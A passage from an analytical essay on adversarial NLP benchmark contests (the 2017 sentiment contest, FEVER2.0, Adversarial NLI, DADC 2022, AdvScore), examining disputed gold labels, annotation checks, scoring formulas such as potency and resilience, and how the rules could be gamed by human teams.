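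A sentence in the guidelines about how to label a claim that Wikipedia calls unclear would have prevented the dispute. So would a short exchange after the first few rejections, since all the claims raised the same question. The builders had some protection because Thorne and Vlachos planned to score systems only on accepted claims, dropping disputed ones instead of giving them new labels that might also be wrong.

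### Other annotators in Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues gave each writer a passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled the model. They described the labels in everyday words as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect", or neither. If the model's answer differed from the target label, the writer explained why the model might have failed, and the example went to two other workers.

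If both workers agreed with the writer, the example counted as a confirmed failure. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. Two workers who agreed on a different label could overrule the writer, but Nie and colleagues used overruled examples only for training. They discarded examples that produced no agreement. An example could therefore enter the test set only if the writer and at least two other people had chosen the same label.

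The writers received a bonus only if the model failed and other people confirmed the label, so a wrong label usually cost them money. In 2017, by contrast, a breaker could gain from a wrong label.

In one example, a spokesman for an organisation that was short of cash said that if it could not make payroll on October 19, it would definitely be able to on October 26. The hypothesis was that the company *will* miss the first date and pay on the second. The writer labelled this neutral because the spokesman had said "if". One checker agreed and another chose contradiction, so a third had to decide and chose neutral.

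The model had answered entailment, which nobody chose, so the checkers agreed that it was wrong even though they disagreed about the gold label. In a task with three labels, a dispute over the gold label therefore doesn't always put the model's failure in doubt. The organisers need to know whether any competent reader would give the same answer as the model.

In another example, a checker made the same mistake as the model. The passage describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, a politician whose younger brother was a novelist. The hypothesis is that he has a brother who was a novelist *and* a politician. The writer chose neutral, since the passage doesn't mention the brother's politics, but the model and one checker labelled it entailment. The third checker sided with the writer, and was surely right. The dissenting checker probably attributed Karanth's political career to his brother. One careless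 reader can cause a split vote, so organisers should look at the sentence before deciding it is ambiguous.

Nie and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 for agreement between the writers and the first two checkers, about the same as for FEVER's ordinary claims. They calculated these figures on the development and test sets after removing the examples that people could not agree on, which inflates them.

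### An expert and a word count

In the 2022 contest, each team wrote 100 questions about supplied passages, and each answer had to be a span of the passage. The Dynabench platform immediately showed the team the model's answer and whether the question had fooled the model. An expert later validated the questions, and the team with the highest *validated* model error rate won.

The DADC Workshop required each question to have only one valid answer in the passage, and teams had to select the shortest span that gave it. Questions could rely on common sense but not on expert knowledge, and they could not ask about the structure of the passage, such as what its third word was. A valid example was one that the model got wrong and "a sufficiently well-trained human answers correctly".

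The platform's instant verdict could not enforce any of this, because it only compared words. It calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the team's answer (*P*) with the share of the team's words that appear in the model's answer (*R*):

> F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the score was above 40%, the platform counted the model's answer as correct. This allows "New York" to match "New York City", but also lets some wrong answers through. Romero Diaz and colleagues asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. Their answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". All four of the model's words appear in the team's seven-word answer, so *P* is 1, *R* is 4/7 and F1 is 73%. The platform accepted the answer, although it names the wrong film.

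They also asked when a walkway was open only to pedestrians. The model gave a closing time of 3:30 pm, but the correct time was 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm in summer. The F1 score is about 53% if each time and word is counted separately, so the platform again marked a wrong answer as right.

Breakers could object to such verdicts by writing "MODELFOOLED" at the start of their explanation. This rule was useful because it gave the expert both the disputed answer and the breaker's argument, which the FEVER2.0 annotators may not have had for the NotClear claims. Romero Diaz and colleagues thought the platform had missed ten of their successes, and admitted that it had credited them with two that were really their own mistakes in selecting an answer. They therefore counted 55 successes out of 100, compared with the platform's 47. Their count is probably closer to the truth, given the examples, but they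 were judging their own work before the expert had seen it.

They also exploited the model's preference for short answers. One of their questions asked for the "full location" of a television plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", and the team wanted "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". The expert would have to decide whether the word "full" makes the short answer wrong. I'd expect

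 most readers to say that it does, though the rule about the shortest correct span gives the model's side an argument.

The platform could also report a success when the question was meaningless. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) describe entering a garbled question about Tweedledum and Tweedledee for a passage about a computer game based on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They selected "September 2004" as the answer, the model chose something else, and the platform reported that they had fooled it. They were exploring the model's habits and kept such experiments separate from their official questions, but the result shows that the instant verdict meant little without a human check.

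Their team ranked first with a model error rate of 62%. This figure was provisional because the expert had not yet validated the results when they wrote their paper. One question in the paper has a doubtful answer. According to the passage, the composer Aaron Copland was excited to be near new French music by Ravel, Roussel, Satie and a group called Les six, whose members included Milhaud, Poulenc and Honegger. In the next sentence, Webern, Berg and Bartók "also impressed him". The team asked which nine composers Copland was excited to be close to, and selected the span from Ravel to Bartók, which contains nine names.

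But Les six had six members, as the name suggests. Ravel, Roussel, Satie and Les six already make nine, and the passage never says that Copland was excited to be close to Webern, Berg or Bartók. The right span should probably end with Les six. The model still failed, because it named only Ravel, Roussel and Satie, and three composers are not nine on any reading. An expert who checks only the gold label might throw out a fair break, while one who checks only the model's answer might put a wrong label into a dataset that other people will use. (The organisers planned to use these questions to test models in the contest's other tracks.)

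An expert can apply a list of detailed rules more consistently than a changing group of crowd workers. But the DADC rules mention only one validator, so that person's mistakes might have gone unnoticed. A second expert could have checked the rejections and any question marked "MODELFOOLED" with modest extra effort.

### Mistakes and disagreements

More checking helps when a label is a mistake. Kim and Allan print a claim that nobody has been executed in the Republic of Ireland since 1960, and give its label as Refuted. Their evidence is that the last person to be executed there died in 1954. The claim is therefore supported, and anyone who reads the evidence carefully will say so. (The error may be only in the paper and not in the team's submission.)

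Other labels depend on the reader. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil took a review that compared a film to Shakespeare, Beckett and Dostoyevsky, changed the comparisons to E. L. James, who wrote *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and "Paulo Coelho quotes", and labelled the new version negative. Most film critics would take it as a sneer, but a fan of Coelho's novels could take it as praise, and somebody who has heard of neither author may have no idea. Asking more people would give the organisers a better estimate of how readers divide, but it would not give them a single right answer unless they first decided whose reading counts.

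When Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) reviewed the Adversarial NLI development sets in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, they recorded an "error" if their expert disagreed with the gold label, and separately marked a pair "ambiguous" if several labels seemed appropriate. They expected the ambiguous pairs to show the kind of inherent disagreement between annotators that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied. People may prefer different labels at first even though each would accept the other's as possible.

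One ambiguous pair gives 2012 as the release year of a television film of *Henry V*, then adds that the film "is 7 years old this year". The right label depends on when someone wrote the second sentence and the month the film came out. A similar hypothesis in the dataset gives the age of *Toolbox Murders* as both 41 and 15 years, because films of that name came out in 1978 and 2004. Both checkers agreed with the writer that this was true, as it was in 2019. A system that correctly labels it false today would be marked wrong.

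Agreement can also hide a second reasonable reading. In another example, the premise was that a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing in a survey, and the hypothesis was "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both checkers labelled this a contradiction, so the model's answer of entailment counted as a failure.

In ordinary conversation, "some" suggests "not all", so the three people had a good reason for their label. But logically, anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it. A standard test in philosophy of language treats "not all" as only a suggestion if the speaker can add "in fact, all of it" without contradicting herself. The sentence about Greg easily passes this test, so the model's answer is defensible. The unanimous vote didn't show this, either because three people are too few to represent every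 competent reader or because the literal reading didn't occur to them.

If a gold label is mistaken, organisers can correct it and score the systems again. If competent readers disagree about the label, organisers can drop the input or accept every label that a substantial share of readers would defend. Accepting several labels would keep the payroll example as a break, because no reader defended the model's answer, but the model's answer in the Greg example would count as correct. In a task with only two labels, every answer would be accepted, so dropping the input is the only sensible choice.

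### Errors that survive the check

Some wrong labels remain even after several people have agreed on them. Nie and colleagues had a linguist review 500 development examples from each round, all of them failures that other annotators had confirmed. The linguist flagged 4% of the pairs in the first round and 3% in each of the others as ambiguous or having a debatable label.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, an expert with ten years' experience in linguistics and inference tasks read all 3,200 development pairs, which took several hundred hours. The expert disagreed with the gold label in 3.3% of pairs in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third, or about 84 pairs altogether. These rates are low for inputs that people wrote to be confusing, and much lower than the roughly 50% of apparent failures that the checkers had not confirmed.

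Some of these errors are debatable. In one example from Williams and colleagues, the passage is a set of instructions for playing limbo with a pole or a broom, and the hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance. The gold label was neutral, but the expert disagreed, presumably because most people know that limbo is a dance. But that fact isn't in the passage, so an annotator who followed FEVER's advice about Shakira and used no outside knowledge would choose neutral.

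The true error rate could also be higher than the expert's figures. The expert's main job was to identify the kind of reasoning behind each gold label, so the expert could see the label while working. Justifying a label that is already there is easier than arriving at it independently.

Ding and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to verify existing answers in entity linking, the task of deciding which person, place or thing a name refers to. The annotators approved the models' predictions at least as often as the gold labels. One explanation is that the models were very good and the gold labels were flawed. Another is people's tendency to approve any plausible answer they are shown.

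Organisers can guard against this by having adjudicators label each input before they see the breaker's label or the system's answer. If an adjudicator's label differs from the breaker's, the organisers can then show the adjudicator the breaker's explanation and ask whether it changes the verdict. This second step would have let Kim and Allan point to the sentence about Droz-Farny's missing proof.

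## How breakers and builders were scored

Once each input has a gold label, the organisers can count the systems' failures, but they still have to decide how many points each failure should earn. Breaking a strong system is harder than breaking a weak one, and a failure on a mislabelled input shouldn't earn any points. The 2017 contest adjusted its breaker scores only for the strength of the systems, while FEVER2.0 adjusted only for the quality of the inputs.

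### The 2017 breaker score

Ettinger and colleagues define a breaker's score as an average over all the systems:

> score(*j*) = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* [ acc(*i*) × break(*i*, *j*) / |*D*(*j*)| ]

Here *j* is the breaker, *N* is the number of systems, and Σ*ᵢ* sums over all systems *i*. The accuracy of system *i* on the development sentences is acc(*i*). *D*(*j*) is the breaker's set of test cases, |*D*(*j*)| is the number of cases in it, and break(*i*, *j*) is the number that broke system *i*. A case breaks a system if the system gets exactly one sentence of the pair right.

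Suppose a breaker submits 100 pairs against two systems. One is 90% accurate and breaks on 40 pairs, which gives 0.9 × 40% = 36%. The other is 60% accurate and breaks on 70 pairs, which gives 0.6 × 70% = 42%. The breaker's score is the average, 39%.

The organisers included accuracy in the score so that breaking a generally strong system would count for more. The weighting only partly corrects for how easy weak systems are to break. If a system's errors are unrelated to the edits, a 60% accurate system breaks on 48% of pairs by chance, and a 90% accurate one on 18%. After weighting, these breaks are still worth 28.8 points against the weak system and 16.2 against the strong one.

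Utrecht won with 31.17, followed by Ohio State with 28.66, Melbourne with 19.28 and VTeX with 7.48. Li and colleagues report the break rates behind these scores but identify the breakers by number. The final scores make it easy to match each number to a team. In the table below, the number of pairs, the average break rate and the product are calculated from their figures.

| Breaker | Pairs | Average official break rate | Published average weight | Rate × weight | Published score |
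|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 49 | 37.2% | 0.84 | 31.3 | 31.17 |
| Ohio State | 99 | 36.3% | 0.79 | 28.7 | 28.66 |
| Melbourne | 42 | 25.6% | 0.75 | 19.2 | 19.28 |
| VTeX | 97 | 9.1% | 0.83 | 7.6 | 7.48 |

The products differ slightly from the published scores because the organisers applied a separate weight to each system, and the table uses rounded averages.

### Broken pairs divided by sentences

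Ohio State's official break rate is 36.3%, half the 72.6% that Mahler and colleagues report for their pairs. The scoring program most likely counted broken pairs but divided by the number of sentences, and every pair has two.

The individual rates support this. Ohio State's 99 pairs contain 198 sentences, and its official rate against one system, Strawman, is 35.35%, or 70 out of 198. Its rates against the other five systems also correspond to whole numbers of pairs. Together, the six rates give 431 breaks in 594 attempts (99 pairs against six systems), or 72.6%. The same division reproduces every rate for the other three teams, allowing for rounding, if they submitted the numbers of pairs in the table.

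The break rates as shares of pairs are 74.5% for Utrecht, 72.6% for Ohio State, 51.2% for Melbourne and 18.2% for VTeX. The mistake halved every team's rate, so it didn't change the ranking, but it made the systems look much better than they were. A breaker whose every pair broke every system would have had an official rate of 50%. Four of the six systems broke on more than half of the pairs and also got both sentences wrong in some of the others, yet Li and colleagues concluded from the official rates that each system could handle more than half of the breakers' examples.

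### Which weight the organisers used

The sources also disagree about the weight. Ettinger and colleagues say it was accuracy on the development sentences. Li and colleagues and Mahler and colleagues say it was the system's F1 score on the original sentences in the breaker's own pairs.

F1 combines two measures of how well a system finds, say, the positive sentences. Precision (*P*) is the share of the sentences it calls positive that are positive. Recall (*R*) is the share of the positive sentences that it calls positive. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The Dynabench platform applied the same formula to the words of an answer, but here it applies to sentences. Suppose that 50 of 100 sentences are positive, and a system calls 60 positive, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.73. Its accuracy is 70%, which is close to its F1, but accuracy and F1 can differ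 more when a system strongly favours one label.

The two teams seem to be right about the weight. Every breaker faced the same six systems, so weights based on the development sentences would have been the same for everyone. A team's average weight would still depend on which systems it broke most often, but Utrecht and Ohio State spread their breaks across the systems in such similar proportions that their averages could differ by at most 0.03, whatever the six accuracies were. Dividing each team's published score by its break rate gives average weights that differ by almost 0.05.

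Utrecht and Ohio State were nearly tied on break rate, at 37.2% and 36.3%. About two thirds of Utrecht's lead in score came from the weight, which was higher because the systems did better on the original sentences Utrecht had picked. If one Utrecht pair that broke all six systems had broken none of them, Utrecht's break rate would have been slightly below Ohio State's. Utrecht would still have won because of its higher weight, but the scores don't show that its edits were clearly better at breaking systems.

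Accuracy on the development sentences would have been a better weight. It measures a system's strength, whereas F1 on a breaker's own originals also depends on how easy those originals are. Melbourne had the lowest weight, probably because its program and the people who filtered the output tended to keep pairs with difficult originals. Li and colleagues took the low weight as a sign that their method generated difficult sentences, but the weight covers only the original sentences, which their program did not write.

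Melbourne's break rate also varied a lot between systems. Its 42 pairs broke one system, a sentence-based network, 33 times and each of the others between 17 and 23 times. Melbourne had entered that network itself as a builder, and its program had practised on it. Without that system, Melbourne's break rate would fall from 51.2% to 45.7% of pairs.

### Two rankings of the 2017 builders

The organisers scored builders on average F1 across all the breakers' sentences, both original and edited, and on the percentage of test cases that broke the system. A good builder has a high F1 and a low break rate. The last two columns are calculated from Li and colleagues' table, with all 287 pairs as the total.

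| System | Average F1 | Official break rate | Broken pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 0.528 | 25.43% | 146 | 50.9% |
| Phrase-based network | 0.518 | 24.39% | 140 | 48.8% |
| Bag-of-n-grams | 0.510 | 24.74% | 142 | 49.5% |
| Sentence-based network | 0.490 | 28.57% | 164 | 57.1% |
| DCNN | 0.483 | 25.09% | 144 | 50.2% |
| RNTN | 0.457 | 25.96% | 149 | 51.9% |

Strawman had the best F1, although its creator, Kyunghyun Cho, had meant it as a naive baseline. It combines five classifiers that look at single words and two-word sequences. Melbourne's phrase-based network, which learned from labelled phrases, broke on the fewest pairs. It broke on only two fewer than bag-of-n-grams, a simple classifier using sequences of up to three words, and six fewer than Strawman, so a few doubtful labels could change the order.

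The rankings differ because a system that gets both sentences wrong loses F1 but avoids a break. Suppose two systems each break on 50 of 100 pairs. If one gets both sentences right in the other 50 pairs and the other gets both wrong, their accuracies are 75% and 25%, despite the same break rate. A less extreme version of this probably explains why RNTN, a Stanford network that combines words according to sentence structure, had a much lower F1 than Strawman but broke on only three more pairs.

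For a builder, F1 is therefore the safer measure of overall quality, while the break rate is more useful for measuring how much the edits mattered. Neither figure is impressive here, since tossing a coin would do about as well. But the real systems' average F1 on the original sentences was at least 0.75, so they must have done much worse on the edited ones to end up near 0.5 overall.

### Potency and resilience

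Nothing in the 2017 formulas lowered a breaker's score for a wrong label or bad grammar. FEVER2.0 added a correctness rate, the share of a breaker's claims that the organisers accepted as grammatical, correctly labelled and within the guidelines. In the contest's overview, Thorne and colleagues define the breaker's score, potency, as:

> Potency(*a*) = *c*(*a*) × (1/|*S*|) × Σ*ₛ* [ 1 − *f*(*s*, *a*) ]

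In this formula, *a* is the breaker (the "adversary") and *c*(*a*) is its correctness rate. *S* is the set of systems, |*S*| is the number of them, and the sum covers every system *s*. The FEVER score of system *s* on the breaker's claims is *f*(*s*, *a*), a number from 0 to 1, so 1 − *f*(*s*, *a*) is the share of claims on which the system failed to give the right label with sufficient evidence. The average of this share across systems, without the correctness rate, is the *raw potency*.

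A builder's score on the breakers' claims is its resilience, where *A* is the set of breakers:

> Resilience(*s*) = Σ*ₐ* [ *c*(*a*) × *f*(*s*, *a*) ] / Σ*ₐ* *c*(*a*)

A system's resilience is the average of its FEVER scores on the breakers' claims, weighted by each breaker's correctness rate. Suppose one breaker has a correctness rate of 90% and another has 30%. A system that scores 40% on the first breaker's claims and 80% on the second's has a resilience of (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 1.2, or 50%. If the two scores were swapped, its resilience would be 70%. An unweighted average would be 60% in both cases.

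### The experiment behind the measures

Thorne and colleagues tested these measures on six fact-checking systems in their study of automatic attacks. They applied several attacks to the 9,999 claims in a FEVER test set and evaluated a sample of 1,000 altered claims from each attack, with equal numbers of each label. They read about 100 claims per attack to estimate correctness, without knowing which attack had produced each one.

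One attack used 61 hand-written rules based on common patterns in FEVER claims. Of these, 19 kept the label and 42 changed it by adding a negation. A second attack replaced words with related ones from a dictionary database, then paraphrased the claim by translating it into another language and back. A third, SEARs (semantically equivalent adversarial rules), searches automatically for small rewordings that make a model change its answer. Two of the three SEARs rule sets came from attacking the best FEVER system, one using all of the development claims and the other a sample of 1,000. The third set came from attacking a sentiment classifier.

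| Attack | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| No change to the claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, all development claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, sentiment classifier | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| Paraphrasing | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

Adjusting for correctness moved the paraphrasing attack from first place to last. The SEARs attacks all had higher raw potency than the unaltered claims but scored lower after the adjustment, because their loss in correctness outweighed their gain in difficulty.

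Even the unaltered claims have a potency of 43.46%, because potency measures the distance from a perfect score and the systems scored well below that on ordinary claims. A breaker with a potency of 50% may therefore have made the task only slightly harder.

The correctness rates are rough estimates because there were only about 100 claims per attack. The true rate for paraphrasing could easily be nine points above or below 34%, so there is some doubt about whether it was worse than the sentiment version of SEARs. The hand-written rules were clearly better than both.

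The resilience formula made much less difference than the potency formula. The most resilient system was Transformer, which the team Papelo had entered in the first FEVER contest. It scored 56.36% on the hand-written rules, 58.26%, 62.66% and 68.67% on the three SEARs attacks, and 44.24% on the paraphrases. Its published resilience of 58.66% is the average of these scores, weighted by each attack's correctness rate. An unweighted average gives 58.04%. For all six systems, the weighting changes the result by less than 1.5 points and leaves the order the same, because a system that did well against one attack tended to do well against the others.

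### How correctness reordered the breakers

The correctness rate changed which team won the contest. Kim and Allan, who competed as NbAuzDrLqg, report a raw potency of 79.66%, the highest of the qualifying teams. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, report 78.80% for their own team. TMLab won easily because its claims were correct much more often.

| Breaker | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
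|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 78.80% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 68.51% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Rule-based baseline | 60.34% | 82.33% | 49.68% |

NbAuzDrLqg fell to third place, behind Columbia University's team, CUNLP. Papelo's claims had a potency of 64.79% but did not qualify because they were all NotEnoughInfo. Raw potencies for CUNLP and the baseline come from *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020), which describes CUNLP's work. *DeSePtion* gives TMLab's raw potency as 79.97%, but this must be a mistake, since 79.97% × 84.81% is 67.8%, not the official 66.83%.

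NbAuzDrLqg's correctness rate is uncertain. The official 64.71% corresponds to 66 of the 102 test claims that Hidey and colleagues list for the team, but Kim and Allan's own table lists only 61 acceptable claims out of 101. Two types of claim seem to account for the difference of five. The overview reports 38 accepted claims comparing the areas of regions and 18 accepted NotEnoughInfo claims, while Kim and Allan count 36 and, if their two NotEnoughInfo types belong together, 15. The organisers may have revised a few verdicts after sending the team its results, or the team may have miscounted. A clerical error is plausible because the team's table also prints several correctness rates next to the wrong types of claim.

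The five claims could affect the ranking. With 61 of 101 claims correct, NbAuzDrLqg's potency would be about 48.1%, below the rule-based baseline. The overview says that all the breakers were more potent than the baseline, but whether this is true of NbAuzDrLqg depends on which count is right.

### Whether rejected claims count

The sources differ on whether raw potency covers all of a breaker's claims or only the accepted ones. In the rules they published before the contest, Thorne and Vlachos calculate it from accepted claims only and then multiply it by the acceptance rate. The formula in the later overview doesn't include this restriction. Niewiński and colleagues describe raw potency as the percentage of incorrect predictions but don't say which claims it covers. Hidey and colleagues describe the final score as "the potency of correct examples", which leaves out the multiplication.

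Suppose a breaker submits 100 claims and the organisers accept 60. A system fails on 30 of the accepted claims. It answers all 40 rejected claims correctly, but their gold labels are wrong, so the contest software marks these answers as failures too.

- If only accepted claims count, the raw potency is 30/60, or 50%, and the final score is 60% of that, or 30%.
- If all claims count, the raw potency is 70/100, or 70%, and the final score is 42%.

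The 40 false breaks are worth 12 points under the second rule. The breaker would still have done better without them, since the 60 correct claims alone would have scored 50%. But a wrong label also adds to the raw potency, which partly offsets the penalty.

The contest seems to have counted all claims, not just the accepted ones. The eight systems gave 816 answers to NbAuzDrLqg's 102 claims, and 650 failures out of 816 matches its 79.66%. They gave 528 answers to its 66 accepted claims, and no whole number of failures out of 528 rounds to 79.66%. Similarly, TMLab's 78.80% matches 498 failures out of the 632 answers to all its claims, but no whole number of failures out of the 536 answers to its accepted claims.

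The overview also gives the systems' average scores on most of the accepted claims. These averages and the totals are enough to estimate what the teams would have scored under the rules Thorne and Vlachos had published.

| Breaker | Official potency | Calculated potency, accepted claims only |
|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 66.83% | 63.6% |
| CUNLP | 55.79% | 53.8% to 57.6% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 51.54% | 44.4% to 51.2% |

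TMLab's figure is exact because all 134 correct answers that the systems gave on its claims were for accepted claims written by its text-generating program. Every system must therefore have failed on all 12 of TMLab's rejected claims, and the official score credited the team for those failures. The other two teams have ranges because the overview gives no score for some of their accepted claims. The order of the three teams stays the same, but NbAuzDrLqg might have finished below the baseline.

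The earlier rule is better because it gives a breaker no credit for a failure on a claim the organisers rejected. It is also easy to interpret, since multiplying the failure rate on accepted claims by the acceptance rate gives the share of all submitted answers that were legitimate failures.

### Builders in FEVER2.0

Papelo, the team behind Transformer, had the highest resilience in the contest too, although it came seventh of eight on ordinary FEVER claims.

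| System | FEVER score on ordinary claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

The same system had a resilience of 58.66% in the earlier experiment, 21 points higher. The resilience of the other three systems that took part in both experiments, UNC, UCLMR and Athene, also fell by between 14 and 21 points. Resilience therefore depends on which attacks a system faced, so we can only compare the resilience of systems that faced the same ones.

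Thorne and Vlachos originally planned to pool all the accepted claims and calculate one FEVER score for each system. The final formula instead averages over breakers. The published scores fit this formula well. The eight resiliences average 28.55%, which is also the average the formula gives when applied to the four breakers' raw potencies and correctness rates. Pooling all the claims would have given an average of 33.3%.

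Averaging over breakers prevents a team with hundreds of similar claims from dominating the result, but it gives small teams a lot of influence. TMLab's 79 test claims made up 27% of a builder's resilience, while CUNLP's 501 made up 26%, so each TMLab claim counted more than six times as much as a CUNLP claim. DOMLIN finished 0.01 points behind UCLMR, so one TMLab claim could have reversed their order.

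CUNLP's repaired system had a resilience of 36.61%, up 3.69 points, and an ordinary FEVER score of 68.80%, up 1.72 points. Kim and Allan describe a much larger gain, from 32.92% to 68.80%, because they compare the old system's resilience with the new system's score on ordinary claims. They infer that the team found the breakers' claims fairly easy to adapt to, but the repaired system still failed on nearly two-thirds of those claims.

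### Human performance as the reference

Neither contest compared the systems with people taking the same test. Potency measures how far the systems fall short of a perfect score, even if nobody could achieve one. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, AdvScore, that is high only when skilled people answer a question correctly and models don't.

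AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each question from everyone's answers. Let *β* be the skill of a person or model, *θ* the difficulty of a question, and *γ* its discriminability, which is how strongly success on it depends on skill. Then:

> Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*)))

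If skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If skill is one unit above difficulty and *γ* is 1, it is 73%. If *γ* is 0, everyone has a 50% chance. Sung and colleagues give "What is a capital of Georgia?" as an example of a question with low discriminability. Both Atlanta and Tbilisi are good answers, and knowing more geography doesn't help you guess which one the writer meant.

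The score for a question is:

> AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*)

The margin *μ* is the estimated probability that a skilled human answers correctly minus the same probability for a skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The term *δ* measures how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, and is meant to lower the score of ambiguous questions. The term *κ* is a bonus for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. Sung and colleagues define it using the area under a curve, but for positive *γ* that area equals *γ*, so *κ* = 1 − exp(−*γ*).

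Suppose a question has *θ* = 0 and *γ* = 1, the skilled humans have *β* = 1, and the skilled models have *β* = 0. The humans have a 73% chance of answering correctly and the models have a 50% chance, so *μ* is 0.23. *κ* is 0.63, and if *δ* is 0.05, the AdvScore is about 0.36. If the models did better than the humans, *μ* and the AdvScore would both be negative.

The ambiguity term, *δ*, doesn't seem to work as intended, at least when calculated from these estimated probabilities. If a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, every expert has the same 50% chance and *δ* is zero. The question still gets a low score, but only because humans and models have the same chance, which makes the margin zero too. *δ* tends to be larger for questions that depend heavily on skill, which are the ones *κ* rewards.

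Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for four datasets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. They created one of the datasets, AdvQA, by holding a competition in which people wrote questions with live feedback from several models. Editors and contestants removed badly written questions, which reduced the set from 399 to 182. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin (*μ*) | Disagreement (*δ*) | Bonus (*κ*) |
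|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

(The paper's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, but only 0.09 is consistent with its score.)

One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS". A human answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia", and the margin for this question was 0.19. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but fell sharply over the next four years as newer models entered the calculation. Bamboogle and FM2, a set of fact-checking claims, have had negative scores since 2022, which means that models did better than people, even though Bamboogle's questions were designed to be hard for models. AdvQA declined least, but the same researchers designed the measure and gave prizes to the writers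 with the highest AdvScores, so this isn't independent confirmation that AdvQA is the best dataset.

AdvScore would treat many of the doubtful breaks in the earlier contests more sensibly. Ohio State's sentence "I think it's a film", with its negative label, broke five systems and earned the team points for each. If skilled readers also disagreed with the label about half the time, the sentence would earn little under AdvScore. A sentence with a clearly wrong gold label would usually earn no more, since skilled people would be marked wrong along with the models. AdvScore can reveal a problem from the answers alone, whereas potency depends on a judge noticing the wrong label.

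The FEVER2.0 claims about the areas of regions are a harder case. No system earned a point on the 38 that the organisers accepted. One was that Nerva, a town in Spain, is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Most people could reject that claim immediately, but the contest also required three particular sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. Testing people on the same task would have shown whether the claims were hard only for machines or whether people also had trouble finding all the evidence.

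The main drawback of AdvScore is the human effort it requires. Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 human responses for AdvQA's 182 questions, about ten per question, and they acknowledge that the need for expert answers makes the measure hard to use. The 2017 contest was small enough to use a simpler measure. At ten responses per sentence, its 287 pairs would have needed 5,740 judgements of whether a short review is positive or negative. The organisers could then have reported the share of pairs on which a typical reader "broke" alongside the rate for each system.

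## What the scoring rules encouraged

Teams in the 2017 contest and FEVER2.0 could raise their scores without finding more weaknesses in the systems. It is hard to tell whether any team did this on purpose, because a team that wasn't trying to exploit the scoring could have submitted the same sentences. But we can work out how much each strategy would have raised a team's score and whether the submissions are consistent with it.

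### Submitting only the strongest pairs

The 2017 breaker score was a rate, so a team could raise it by leaving out pairs that broke few systems. According to Mahler and colleagues, the organisers had asked for 100 pairs but did not penalise smaller sets. Utrecht won with 49 pairs, and Ohio State came second with 99.

Ohio State's results give an idea of what selection was worth. Four of its pairs broke no system at all. Without them, its break rate would have risen from 72.6% of pairs to 75.6%, slightly above Utrecht's 74.5%. Another 23 pairs broke no more than half of the systems. If the team had left out all 27, its break rate would have been at least 84% and its official score at least 33, enough to beat Utrecht's 31.17. (This assumes that the weight for the original sentences stayed the same.)

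All six systems got the original "a little too willing" sentence right and the "just willing enough" version wrong, so under this formula Ohio State could have won easily by submitting only that pair.

Ohio State couldn't have known exactly which pairs would fail, because breakers had no access to the systems. As a partial substitute, Li and colleagues at Melbourne could test pairs on their own classifier and drop those that barely affected it. They report this openly, and the rules allowed it. VTeX, which came last, was also selective, but the team says it looked for meaningful changes rather than likely breaks.

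Utrecht's small set is not good evidence that the team held anything back. Breakers had about a week, and Ohio State's team of eight found it hard to write 100 pairs.

Submitting only the strongest pairs does no harm if the organisers just want a collection of good tests, but it is a problem when they compare teams. A breaker who submits 49 strong pairs scores higher than one who submits the same 49 plus 50 slightly weaker ones, even though the second breaker gives the organisers more material.

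One remedy is to divide every team's breaks by 100, however many pairs it submits. Ohio State would then have won with about 28.4 points, followed by Utrecht with 15.3, Melbourne with 8.1 and VTeX with 7.3. But extra pairs could then never lower a score, so teams would have a reason to add weak ones. It would be better to have each team name its best 40 pairs in advance and compare only those, which would have been possible in 2017 because every team had at least 42.

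### Choosing easy originals

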